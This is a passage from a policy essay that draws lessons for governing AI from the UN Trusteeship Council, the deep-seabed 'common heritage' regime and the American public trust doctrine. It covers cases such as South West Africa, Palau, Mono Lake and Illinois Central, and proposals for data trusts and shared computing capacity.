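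After almost four more years of argument, the Court ruled in July 1966 that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the case. The judges split seven to seven, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, broke the tie with his casting vote. By then, illness, a death and a dispute over one judge's participation had changed which judges were sitting. The majority held that South Africa had been answerable to the League as a body for its treatment of the inhabitants, so a single member could sue over its own interests, such as the treatment of its missionaries, but not over the treatment of the inhabitants.

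The inhabitants could not sue because they were not a state, the League no longer existed, and the UN cannot bring a case against a state in the Court. So South Africa had a duty, as the Court had said in 1950, but nobody had standing to get a binding judgment on it. Morice's lawyers had persuaded an English court to strike down a gift because nobody could enforce it, but here the lack of an enforcer left South Africa, the trustee, in possession of the territory.

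The Court has since become more open to such cases. In 2012 it allowed Belgium to sue Senegal under the UN convention against torture, because every party has an interest in the others keeping the convention. A treaty on AI could remove doubt by giving every member a right to sue, though states would still have to be willing to use it against a powerful member.

In October 1966 the General Assembly instead voted 114 to two, with three abstentions, to declare the mandate over. In 1970 the Security Council called South Africa's continued presence illegal. The Court agreed by thirteen votes to two in an advisory opinion in June 1971, and also told other states not to treat South Africa's rule as lawful.

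South Africa rejected the opinion and stayed. Namibia became independent in March 1990, more than 23 years after the Assembly's vote, following a long guerrilla war and a 1988 settlement that also covered the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. The UN's decisions stopped South Africa from gaining recognition for its rule, and the UN supervised the elections before independence. But a trustee that keeps its army in the territory can stay long after it has lost the right to be there.

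### The last trust territory and proposals for a new role

By 1976 the American islands in the Pacific were the only trust territory left. The Council was also no longer split equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not, because its only members besides the United States were the other permanent members of the Security Council. According to vLex, the Council approved one late mission to Palau, at the invitation of the United States, by three votes to one, with the United States, Britain and France in favour.

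Palau remained a trust territory the longest because of a dispute over nuclear weapons. Its constitution required a three-quarters majority vote to allow them into the country, and the United States wanted an agreement that left it free to bring them in. The agreement repeatedly won a majority but fell short of three quarters. Palau lowered the threshold in 1992, approved the agreement in 1993 and became independent in October 1994. The Council then suspended its work, though LSE's *Trusteeship Council* notes that it may still meet at the request of the General Assembly or the Security Council.

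Since then people have disagreed about whether to abolish the Council or give it a new role. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, proposed making it a trustee of the global environment and of shared areas such as the oceans. In 2005 world leaders agreed that the UN should delete the Council from the Charter, but member states never made the amendment. In 2021 António Guterres suggested that it become a forum for governments and others to act on behalf of future generations, with a role in advising on global commons and global risks. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* argues for a wider role partly on the grounds that one of the Charter's articles on trusteeship refers to "areas". But elsewhere in the same chapter the Charter plainly refers to territories and their inhabitants, and it reserves seats on the Council for states. Guterres's version would almost certainly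 need a Charter amendment, which two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify.

Damodaran (2025), a former UN official who represents the University for Peace at the UN, applies the idea to AI in *The Opportunity in the Storm*. He regards AI as part of the global commons and wants a revived Council to be its trustee. The Council would act on evidence from academic networks and take preventive action for future generations. He recognises that an agency of governments alone would not be enough, since private companies control so much of the technology. He also argues that no country should be able to exempt itself from agreed action, which would be a big change from a system that states joined by consent.

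Much of Damodaran's plan repeats the earlier SDG Action article, which was about climate change. The plan leaves out the parts of the old Council that would be most useful for AI: it has no questionnaire for developers, no inspections and no right of petition. He even counts it as an advantage that academic networks would save the Council from listening to individual experts or organisations, though the old Council learned a good deal by listening to people like Olympio.

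### Applying the Council's methods to AI

Reports, petitions and visits could work for AI with fairly modest changes. A council could send every developer of advanced AI the same questions about its safety tests, serious incidents and release plans, and publish as much of the answers as security allowed. Annual reports would be too infrequent because a company may release several models a year, so the council would also need a report before each major release. It could accept petitions from anyone, including employees who wanted to stay anonymous. It would need a large staff to read them, since the Trusteeship Council struggled with fewer than 14,000 communications in two years. Visitors could inspect test records and interview engineers, but they would need to be able to come on dates the company had not agreed to.

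The balance of seats would need more thought. Most of the leading developers are American companies, so the closest equivalent to an administering state is the government that regulates them. If countries with leading developers had half the votes and tied proposals failed, they could protect their own companies from scrutiny. The exemption for strategic areas would be an even bigger problem. Governments are likely to claim that the most powerful systems are matters of national security, and outsiders have the strongest reason to want those systems inspected.

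Even with all these changes, the council could only gather information. The Marshall Islanders had a right to petition, a sympathetic minority on the Council and a strong case, but the tests continued for another four years. A council for AI would need either the legal power to stop a model's release or control over something that developers and their governments want, as France wanted to end its agreement over Togoland. Member states could give it that control by barring a company from selling its models in their countries until the council had approved the company's reports. The threat would have little effect unless several countries with large markets took part, and a company using a dangerous system only internally could ignore it.

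## The deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country or company may own the floor of the deep ocean. The International Seabed Authority, a body of governments, manages the minerals there on behalf of mankind. A company is supposed to get the Authority's permission before mining starts, which gives the Authority a power that the Trusteeship Council lacked. But it has never issued a contract for commercial mining, and since 2025 the United States has been preparing to license mining without the Authority.

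### Arvid Pardo's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, spent most of a morning telling the General Assembly's First Committee about the ocean floor. He was mainly interested in manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt (*First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). He cited an estimate that the nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. He believed commercial mining was imminent.

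Existing law worried Pardo because it favoured whoever got there first. A state could acquire unclaimed land by occupying it, and the more remote the land, the less control the state had to show. He expected the few countries with the right technology to divide up the seabed as European powers had divided Africa, and said that "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He also feared that these countries would put missiles on the seabed, and that cheap metal from the sea would ruin countries that mined it on land.

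An American congressman had already asked "why the rush?" and argued that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone could mine the seabed. Pardo replied that governments should consider the question before events became irreversible. People now have much the same argument about regulating AI.

The phrase was not new, since a conference of lawyers had called the high seas the common heritage of all mankind that July. Pardo worked out what it should mean and got governments to negotiate over it. He wanted an agency to take charge of the ocean floor "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries", as Elisabeth Mann Borgese quotes him in her introduction to his book *The Common Heritage* (1975). He avoided the word "property" because in Roman law an owner may misuse a thing as well as use it. In his view, heritage gave people a right to use something without owning it,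 and a duty to pass it on.

Some delegations complained that the phrase "common heritage of mankind" had no legal content, and Brazil tried to answer them in a UN General Assembly debate in 1969. The Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It barred any state or person from appropriating the deep seabed and said that a future treaty would set up the system for managing it. The United States supported the declaration, but later argued that the principle would have no binding content until the United States had accepted a treaty.

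### What the Convention requires

The Convention calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area", which covers about half of the world's ocean floor. Lawyers usually divide the common heritage doctrine into five elements, each of which has some basis in the section of the Convention titled *Principles Governing the Area*. That section opens with Article 136, which declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind.

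| Element | Article | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No appropriation | 137 | No state, company or person may own any part of the Area, and nobody may recognise a claim to do so |
| Common management | 137 | Mankind as a whole holds all rights in the minerals, and the Authority acts on its behalf |
| Shared benefits | 140 | The Authority shares out the economic benefits fairly, with particular regard to developing countries and peoples without self-government |
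| Peaceful use | 141 | All states may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes |
| Care for later generations | 145 | The Authority makes rules to protect the marine environment and conserve its resources |

Article 137 allows private profit. A company with a contract owns the nodules it brings to the surface and can sell them like any other ore, but it cannot own the site or the nodules still lying there. A similar rule for AI might let companies own the products they make with a system but not the system itself.

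Care for later generations has the weakest basis in the text, because none of these articles mentions them. Pardo thought common heritage included a duty to pass it on, but the Convention protects future people only indirectly, through its rules on conservation. This matters for mining because a nodule grows only a few millimetres in a million years.

A special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes involving states, the Authority and mining contractors. Environmental groups and citizens cannot bring a case there. Article 139 makes each state responsible for ensuring that the companies it sponsors obey the rules, but excuses a state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the chamber accepted that this could leave nobody to pay for some damage, for example if a careful state had sponsored a company that went bankrupt.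 It suggested that the Authority consider setting up a compensation fund.

### How the Authority allocates sites

A company that wants to explore the Area needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority, which normally lasts fifteen years. Under the original system for nodules, the applicant must survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve, and the applicant gets a contract for the other. The applicant knows far more about the site than the Authority does, but it has no reason to make one part worse, because it might end up with that part.

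The Authority holds the reserved sites for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority. The Enterprise was meant to let humanity mine its own minerals instead of only taxing mines run by others. It has never mined anything, but it is an important precedent for an international body that would build or own AI.

The Authority's Council, which has 36 members, makes most major decisions. Four seats are for large consumers or importers of the metals, four for the largest investors in seabed mining, and four for major exporters. The other 24 represent developing countries with particular interests, such as landlocked states, and the different regions of the world. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal on a matter of substance needs two thirds of the votes, and fails if a majority in any of the three groups of four opposes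 it. Three large investors can therefore block a proposal that everyone else supports. The developing countries in the remaining seats can also block a proposal if most of them vote against it.

The rules are different for approving a company's plan of work, the document that becomes its contract. A commission of experts examines the plan. If it recommends approval, the plan goes through unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every group, vote to reject it. Two of the four investors could therefore secure approval for a mine that the other 34 members opposed. The Council normally has 60 days to act, according to the text in the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. If the experts advise against a plan, the Council can still approve it under its ordinary rules. These rules favour approval, whereas a body that licensed the release of dangerous AI systems would probably want rejection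 to be the default.

### What the 1994 agreement removed

As first written, the Convention was much more demanding. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and mining companies had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it could not buy the technology elsewhere. The Convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. By late 1993, sixty countries had ratified, enough to bring the Convention into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, so the Authority was about to start work with hardly any members that could pay for it.

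Governments had been discussing changes since 1990, which led to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Its preamble explains the changes by the turn towards "market-oriented approaches" and the wish for every country to take part. The agreement ended the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and an annual fee of $1 million for each contractor. It also dropped a review conference at which three quarters of the members could eventually have changed the system for everyone. The International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) shows the provisions that no longer apply in italics.

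The Enterprise still exists in law, but it must begin with joint ventures. Until it can operate independently, the Authority's staff carry out its functions (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Articles 136, 137 and 140 did not change. The industrial countries could accept that the minerals belonged to mankind once this no longer obliged them to hand over money or technology before mining began.

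Developing countries gave up most of what they had won in the compromise. It brought in Germany, Japan, France and Britain within a few years, and United Nations treaty records now list 172 parties. The United States, which had objected most strongly, signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved the Convention, so the country is not a party.

Pardo had foreseen part of the problem. According to Mann Borgese, he was never enthusiastic about the Enterprise, and his own draft treaty of 1971 relied on licences. He warned in 1970 against putting detailed mining rules into a treaty before anyone had mined nodules commercially, because the rules might be wrong and would be very hard to amend. He preferred a balanced body with clear powers to make rules later. An AI treaty that fixed today's technical thresholds in its text would run the same risk much sooner.

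### The Authority's record

By 2025 the Authority had about thirty exploration contracts with just over twenty contractors, including government bodies or companies from China, Russia, India, France, Germany and Japan. There has been no commercial mining, so the Authority has had no mining revenue to share. Contractors pay fees towards its running costs and train people from developing countries. This training is the main benefit these countries have received so far.

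Even a successful mining industry might not give individuals much. If the Authority had $100 million a year left after its expenses and divided it equally among eight billion people, each would get 1.25 cents. If it divided the money equally among 170 governments, each would get about $590,000, and citizens would have to trust their governments to spend it well. The Authority's finance committee has also discussed putting the money into a common fund.

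The reserved sites have not worked as their designers intended. A developing country may apply for one, but few have the money to explore it. In 2011 Nauru sponsored a company, Nauru Ocean Resources, for a reserved site in the Pacific. That company is now a subsidiary of a Canadian business, The Metals Company, which also owns a contractor sponsored by Tonga. Nauru and Tonga can earn money from the arrangement and may well prefer it to having no mine. But a foreign company would take much of the profit from sites the Authority was holding for poorer countries.

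The Authority has had rules for exploring for nodules since 2000, but governments are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, usually called the mining code. They disagree about royalties, environmental limits and inspections, among other things. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gives the Council two years to finish the rules once a state says one of its companies intends to apply to mine. The deadline passed in July 2023 with no code. The Council again failed to adopt one in July 2025. By then, nearly forty countries wanted a ban or a pause on mining.

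Opponents of mining see this delay as a success because it has protected the seabed while scientists learn more about it, but for Nauru it has meant years without the income it was counting on. Both views are reasonable, since the Authority must share the benefits of mining under Article 140 and prevent the harm under Article 145, and neither article specifies which duty takes priority.

### The United States starts its own licensing

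On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine an area of the Pacific that overlaps the site its sister company holds under Nauru's sponsorship. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, objected, as did China and several other members. In July the Council asked its experts to examine whether any contractors were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency that handles applications, combined the procedures for exploration licences and mining permits, and the company filed a new application for a larger area.

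The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that only a treaty it has joined could take that freedom away. The 1980 law makes no claim to the seabed. Congress acknowledged in the law that the United States had supported the common heritage principle in 1970, but said the country had expected a later treaty to define the principle. The law also taxed future mining to build a fund for sharing with other countries, but the tax expired in 1990, before any mining had taken place.

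The main argument that the ban on appropriating the seabed binds countries outside the treaty is that it has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. Nearly every country has accepted the ban, and the 1970 declaration, which the United States supported, said that nobody should acquire rights incompatible with the future seabed system. But a country that objects to a custom from early on may not be bound by it, and the United States has opposed this system since the early 1980s. The ban on owning the seabed seems better established as customary law than the International Seabed Authority's exclusive power to license mining.

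If the United States issues a permit, other countries could still make it less valuable. Article 137 forbids members of the Convention to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. The Metals Company has relied on a Swiss-based partner for its mining ship and a Japanese smelter for trial processing, and both Switzerland and Japan are members. They could refuse to let their companies take part, but they may not want to risk a dispute with the United States. South Africa held Namibia for more than two decades without recognition, but a lack of recognition may do more harm to a mining company because it needs customers.

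### The Moon Agreement

The UN tried to apply the same principle to the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already barred countries from claiming territory there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 added that the Moon's natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, and required its members to set up a system for managing them when exploitation was about to become feasible. The drafters avoided the kind of detailed rules that had caused so much trouble for the seabed regime. But countries with space programmes would have had to accept the principle without knowing what it would require of them.

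The Moon Agreement entered into force in 1984 and now has only 17 parties, after Saudi Arabia withdrew. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2015 the United States passed a law letting its citizens own the resources they extract in space. It has since persuaded more than fifty countries to sign the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles under which extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. Some parties to the Moon Agreement have also signed the Accords.

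### Whether AI could be common heritage

Damodaran counts AI among the global commons and wants a revived Trusteeship Council to oversee it. Pardo's writing gives this approach some support. He believed the common heritage included scientific research and values as well as minerals, and pointed out that technology constantly creates new resources.

The unequal distribution of AI also resembles what he feared for the oceans. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that poorer countries depend on systems designed for other people's circumstances. They do not call AI common heritage, but they want resources to be redistributed and these countries to have a real say.

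One objection to treating AI as common heritage is that companies made it, whereas nobody made the seabed's nodules. The usual reply is that the training data is humanity's work. This gives people a reasonable claim to some share, but the size of that share can't be determined from the fact that the data was essential, because chips and engineers were essential too.

The argument from data also favors rich countries, because most of the payment would go to people there if it depended on contribution. According to Okolo and Raji, only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet, and their cultures and languages are underrepresented in AI systems. Article 140, by contrast, gives landlocked Chad a share of the benefits although Chad has contributed nothing to the seabed. A better argument for common heritage in AI is that everyone will live with the consequences of the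 technology, and that a few companies should not decide alone who benefits. That argument does not depend on who wrote the training data, but it also applies to many other powerful technologies, so its supporters need to explain why AI should be treated differently from medicine, for example.

A different problem is that any number of companies can run copies of the same model, whereas only one can mine a given nodule. A treaty that barred ownership of model weights and let everyone use them would amount to open release, which nobody can reverse. If the treaty let only an international body hold the weights, that body would have to guard them as closely as companies do now.

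When something can be copied easily, sharing its benefits is easier than sharing control of it. The UN's treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which entered into force in January 2026, covers marine genetic material and the gene sequences that researchers store as data. Anyone can copy a sequence, and the treaty doesn't prohibit this. It requires richer members to pay into a fund, at first in proportion to their contributions to the treaty's budget. Governments could finance an AI fund in the same way without needing access to any company's model weights, but the fund would not prevent the reckless release of a model.

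### Reserving computing capacity

Computing capacity resembles the nodules more closely than weights or data do, because chips are physical, scarce and countable. Suppose an AI developer that wanted to build a large data centre had to plan two of equal capacity, and an international body then chose one to reserve for countries that had none. Because the developer would not know in advance which one it would keep, it would have no reason to put worse chips in either.

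The seabed's reserved sites suggest two difficulties with reserving data-centre capacity for other countries. First, a mining company gives up only a survey of the reserved half, which costs a tiny fraction of what a mine would, whereas an AI developer or somebody else would have to pay for a second data centre. Second, the countries that received the capacity would need engineers and money to use it. Without these, they might rent it to a large foreign AI company, much as Nauru's site ended up with The Metals Company. A share of the capacity would be worth more to them if it came with staff training and money for running costs.

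A more basic difference is that data centres stand on national territory. No state had to surrender territory to create the Area, which by definition lies outside every country's jurisdiction. An AI treaty would require governments to give up some control over buildings, companies and electricity supplies inside their own borders, which they have resisted more strongly.

### Commons governance as an alternative

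Garrido-Merchán argues that communities should instead run AI resources as a commons in Ostrom's sense. He answers the objection about copying by arguing that, although using a dataset does not diminish it, somebody must still check it, store it and defend its licence, and too little of this work may get done if everyone leaves it to others. His examples include data trusts, whose trustees manage pooled data for the people it concerns, and BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers.

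Ostrom's approach differs from common heritage mainly in who takes part. She found that shared resources last longer when most of the people affected by the rules can help change them, and when the monitors answer to the users. The Seabed Authority gives these powers to governments. For a collection of recordings in a minority language, Ostrom's approach seems clearly better, since the speakers know one another, can agree who may use the recordings and will probably notice misuse.

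Community management is much harder to apply to the most capable AI systems. A dangerous release might harm almost everyone, and so large a group can't monitor a developer the way fishermen watch each other's boats. Few communities could afford to train such a system, and Garrido-Merchán lists access to computing capacity among the main limits on his proposal. He also warns of "openwashing", in which a company calls its system open while keeping the important parts under its control. Communities could still run many datasets and smaller models themselves while a treaty dealt with the largest systems.

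### Resources that somebody already holds

AI developers already have their models, and the history of the law of the sea suggests that this will matter more than any argument about who deserves them. The same Convention that created the Area gave coastal states exclusive rights to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Most of the seabed's known wealth lay close to land, where states had been making claims since the 1940s, and the common heritage covered only what was left. Pardo had worked out how quickly the international area would lose value as these claims spread, and he saw that a seabed authority with little of economic value to manage would be almost pointless.

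Supporters can reply that a treaty could cover only AI systems above a level of capability that none has yet reached, so no developer would have to hand over an existing system. Governments agreed on the seabed before anyone could mine it, partly because most of them did not know who would benefit. Companies unsure of winning the AI race might likewise accept a guaranteed share of the results. A company or country confident of winning would have much less reason to agree, and investors have already paid for systems that do not exist yet and expect to own them.

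The other difficulty is how long the Convention took. It was ready for signature fifteen years after Pardo's speech and took another twelve to enter into force. If governments had begun negotiating over AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same pace would give them a treaty to sign in late 2037. The Convention's negotiators could take that long because mining did not begin as soon as Pardo had expected.

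## The public trust doctrine from harbours to data

The public trust doctrine treats a government as a trustee for its public, and American courts have sometimes used it to let a government take back a public resource from a company. The doctrine has Roman and English roots, and American states first used it to keep shores, rivers and harbours open. In 1821, for example, New Jersey's highest court held that the public had a right to gather oysters in a tidal river. Some lawyers now want to extend the doctrine to data.

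### Chicago's lake bed

In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, running a mile out from its breakwater at Chicago. The area was more than three times the size of the city's outer harbour. The railway agreed to pay a percentage of what it earned there. In 1873 the legislature repealed the grant, and the railway claimed it still owned the land.

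The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state in 1892, by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Field wrote that Illinois held the lake bed in trust for its people, who needed the water for navigation, trade and fishing. The state could part with small pieces, such as land for a wharf, if this helped those uses or did them no substantial harm. It could not give up control of a whole harbour, because later legislatures would need that control, and any grant that tried to do so was "necessarily revocable".

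The railway still kept the use of its tracks and breakwater. It could also keep several piers it had already built if a lower court found that they did not reach too far into navigable water. Field added that a state might owe a company money for improvements made under a grant the state later revoked.

Field admitted that he could cite no earlier case in which a court had struck down such a grant. He thought no government had ever tried to give a company the harbour of a great city. Justice Shiras, dissenting in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois*, thought it well settled that a state could convey its lake bed as freely as its other public land.

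### Joseph Sax's argument

In *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970), Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued that judges should use the doctrine to protect the public from its own officials. A developer who could make a fortune from a public park will lobby hard to get it. The thousands of people who each enjoy the park a little probably won't organise, so officials hear mostly from the developer.

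Sax wanted judges to send contested decisions about parks back to the legislature, not to run the parks themselves. In one of his main examples, a Massachusetts case from 1966, a commission had leased part of a mountain reservation for a ski resort. The state's highest court cancelled the lease because the legislature had never clearly authorised it, so the legislature would have to vote openly for a resort if it wanted one there.

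He was frank about the doctrine's flexibility, calling it "a name courts give to their concerns about the insufficiencies of the democratic process". But lobbyists influence many government decisions, and his description gives judges little guidance on which to review.

### Water for Los Angeles

In 1940 California's water board let Los Angeles take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that fed Mono Lake, a salt lake near Yosemite. The board regretted the likely damage but believed it had no choice, because state law ranked household use above all others. By 1979 the lake's surface had dropped 43 feet and its area had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. One island had become a peninsula, and coyotes could walk across to the gulls nesting there.

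The National Audubon Society, a conservation group, and others sued the city's water department that year. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court*, Justice Broussard (1983) wrote for the California Supreme Court that nobody could acquire a permanent right to take water in a way that harmed the trust. The trust restricted the use of the four streams, though they were not navigable, because draining them damaged a navigable lake. The court also held that any member of the public could bring such a case, rejecting Los Angeles's argument that only a government could. By contrast, no citizen can take a dispute about the deep seabed to the international tribunal.

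The court did not ban the diversions, even though nobody had ever weighed the city's needs against the lake's. Much of California depends on water from distant streams, so the state could approve a diversion even if it harmed a lake. But the state had to consider the harm first, avoid it where feasible, and keep its decision under review.

In the Mono Lake case, California's attorney general argued that the public trust's purposes included anything that benefited the public. Justice Broussard rejected the argument because it would have let the state do whatever it liked with the lake. Ann Cracherode's gift to the Bishop of Durham had much the same defect, since it let him choose any objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved of.

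The judgment left the water board and the courts free to reconsider the city's rights, but did not set the amount of water the lake should get. In 1994 the board set a target about 18 feet above the lake's 1979 level and limited the diversions until the lake reached it. Thirty years later the lake was still several feet below the target.

### Pennsylvania's gas money

In 1971 Pennsylvania's voters approved an environmental amendment to the state constitution by nearly four to one. The amendment, Section 27, makes the state trustee of its public natural resources for all the people, "including generations yet to come". But two years later a lower court applied a three-part balancing test instead of the amendment's text, and judges used that test for decades.

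In *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013), Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down parts of a law that had limited towns' power to keep shale gas wells out of residential areas. Only three of the seven judges relied on Section 27. *Taking the Public Trust Seriously*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that lawyers and government agencies therefore treated the opinion as interesting but not binding.

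A majority adopted the trust argument in 2017, in a dispute over gas income. The state had leased 74,000 acres of its forests for shale gas in 2008, and its oil and gas leases earned more in 2009 than in the previous six decades combined. The legislature, short of money, began moving some of this income from a conservation fund into the general budget, and a campaign group sued. Justice Donohue (2017), in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, held that the state had the duties of a private trustee and that Section 27 controlled how it used the proceeds of selling trust property. The gas was trust property, so the legislature could not treat the royalties as ordinary revenue. Similarly, Daniel could not sell an investment he held for Maya and pay his own bills with the money.

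Justice Baer (2017), who dissented in part, said the court had taken "several monumental steps". He objected to applying the rules of private trusts to a government. Bossert (2017), a Pennsylvania lawyer, expected the case to matter more for how closely judges would review the government's decisions than for the gas money.

### The limits of a court order

In 2015 twenty-one young people sued the United States government in a federal court in Oregon. In *Juliana v. United States*, they argued that the government had violated their constitutional rights and its duty as trustee of the atmosphere by promoting fossil fuels for decades. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs and that federal policy had contributed to it. The plaintiffs wanted the court to order the government to draw up a plan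 to phase out fossil fuel emissions, but the majority held that only Congress and the president could decide on such a plan. A narrower version of the claim also failed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The appeals court never settled whether the federal government is a public trustee.

The judges in the earlier cases were reviewing a particular grant, permit or fund, which they could cancel or send back for a new decision. A court would be in a similar position if citizens sued over one contract between a state and an AI company. Citizens who asked a court to make the government control AI development generally would probably fail, as the *Juliana* plaintiffs did.

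Whether someone can bring a public trust claim also depends on the court. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that opponents of Barack Obama's presidential centre in a Chicago park had no standing to bring their claim in federal court. Illinois state courts have let private individuals bring such claims over parks since 1970.

### Whether judges are rewriting property rights

Los Angeles had an official permit and had spent decades building aqueducts and power stations that relied on it. Critics of the doctrine say that a judge who subjects such a right to a trust is taking property without paying for it, since a state that seized the water would owe compensation. Defenders reply that the city could not lose an unlimited right because it never had one. Dunning (1983), in *The Mono Lake Decision*, saw the ruling as a logical extension of the rules for land, which had let buyers of California's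 tidelands keep their title but not shut out the public.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the owner could have known about the limit. Los Angeles had some warning, because in 1884 California's supreme court had stopped a mining company from dumping gravel that washed down into a navigable river. The Illinois Central had much less warning, if Field was right that no court had ever struck down a similar grant.

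Thomas Merrill, a property scholar, objects that judges who enforce the trust can overrule elected legislatures. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, answers that democracies already keep elections and the police partly out of politicians' control. This is a good defence of some unelected check on legislatures, but judges can't use it to decide which resources to protect. Pennsylvania's voters settled that question for natural resources by writing the trust into their constitution, which also gave companies fair notice. A trust over AI would be easier to defend if a legislature created it before companies invested.

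### Huq's public trust in data

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wants cities and states to pass laws creating trusts over personal data. He would start with location data from phones, cars and sensors. A city would hold legal title to the data for its residents, but companies would keep it on their own servers, so officials would gain no new access. Companies would pay to use the data and accept limits, such as a ban on using people's faces to train facial recognition systems. An official called a data trustee could demand accounts, ask a court to stop a forbidden use and recover misused data. Individuals could also sue.

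New York has gone part of the way towards treating trip data as a public trust, though it does not claim to own the data. Since 2019 it has required Uber and Lyft to report the time, place, route and fare of each trip, which helps it manage traffic and enforce a minimum wage for drivers.

Unlike the water in Mono Lake, data does not run out when people use it. Huq argues that the trust would instead prevent a few companies from using data in ways that worsen inequality and damage democracy. Ordinary regulation could also address those harms, but the trust would add an official with a continuing duty to supervise the data, and limits on what the city itself could do with it.

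He also argues that the trust would not take anyone's property, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that no one can copyright the bare facts in a telephone directory. That seems too quick, because in 1984 the same court held that secret research data belonging to Monsanto, a pesticide maker, could be property for which the government might have to pay. The directory case also doesn't cover the books, pictures and software that developers use as training data, much of which has copyright owners. Huq's argument is therefore much stronger for records of where people go than for most of the text that language models learn from.

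### What a court could order

Suppose a state gave one AI company exclusive use of its public hospitals' anonymised records for twenty years, at a token price. If a law had placed the records in trust, a court could cancel the exclusive right, as in Chicago, or make the state reconsider the deal with patients' interests in mind, as at Mono Lake. Under Pennsylvania's rule, any payment for the records would have to stay in the trust.

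A model that the company had already trained on the records would be harder to deal with. The company could call it an improvement, like the railway's piers, and ask to keep it or be paid for it. A court might instead order the company to delete it. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photographs. But it is better to prevent misuse, and Fahey and Fernandez (2026) point out that technical design can restrict how people use government data. The state could, for instance, make the company train its models on the state's machines, where the company could not copy the records.

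The United States already has something similar for radio spectrum. A broadcaster's licence lets it use a frequency for a limited period without owning it. In 1966 a federal appeals court allowed viewers' representatives to oppose the renewal of a licence for WLBT, a Mississippi television station accused of ignoring its black audience, and in 1969 it overturned the renewal. A court could likewise cancel a spectrum licence that a regulator had wrongly given to an AI company. Losing the licence might disrupt a fleet of robots that relied on the frequency, but the company could still train its models.

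Public computing capacity looks more like a harbour, since one company can crowd out others. If a state leased 90% of a public computing cluster to one company, researchers who needed the machines could ask a court to cancel the lease, but they would first have to show that the cluster was trust property. Field's opinion quoted another judge who distinguished the beds of navigable waters from the New Jersey statehouse, which the state owned much as a private owner would. Computers that a state has bought are more like the statehouse, so the legislature would probably have to declare a trust over them.

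Delay would also be a serious problem. The Pennsylvania group sued in 2012 and won its first supreme court ruling five years later, while Mono Lake's defenders waited fifteen years for new limits on diversions. AI chips could be out of date before a case that long was decided, so a court would have to suspend the lease while it heard the case.

### Privately built model weights

A company that trains a model on private chips, with data it gathered itself, holds no grant that a state could revoke. Before a state could hold the weights in trust, it would have to buy them, or take them and pay compensation, and the public trust doctrine would not help it do either. The doctrine would become useful once the state held the weights, because citizens who learned in time of a planned sale to a favoured contractor could sue to stop it.

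AI companies use public resources, and the Mono Lake court held that the public trust protects a navigable lake from harm caused by diverting its tributaries. If a data centre drained a river that fed such a lake, residents might have a good trust claim. But the claim would protect only the lake, and would give the court no reason to consider whether the company's models were safe. The state could achieve more by attaching conditions to things the company wanted. In return for hospital records or time on a public computing cluster, for example, it could require independent safety tests before any release. A developer with enough data and chips of its own could refuse the offer.

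Even if a state owned the weights, the doctrine's traditional emphasis on public access could be dangerous. A judge who reasoned as the New Jersey court did about oysters might conclude that everyone was entitled to a copy, which would amount to open release. California's courts have since added the preservation of nature to the trust's purposes, so the doctrine can also protect a resource. A law creating a trust over weights would need to state plainly that security takes priority over access.

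The doctrine also protects only a government's own public. Field assumed that Illinois could not hand Chicago's harbour to a foreign state. A farmer in Kenya would have no claim under a Californian trust over AI, and a court might treat sharing the trust's income with him as a breach of the state's duty to Californians.

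## International bodies that would own a dangerous technology

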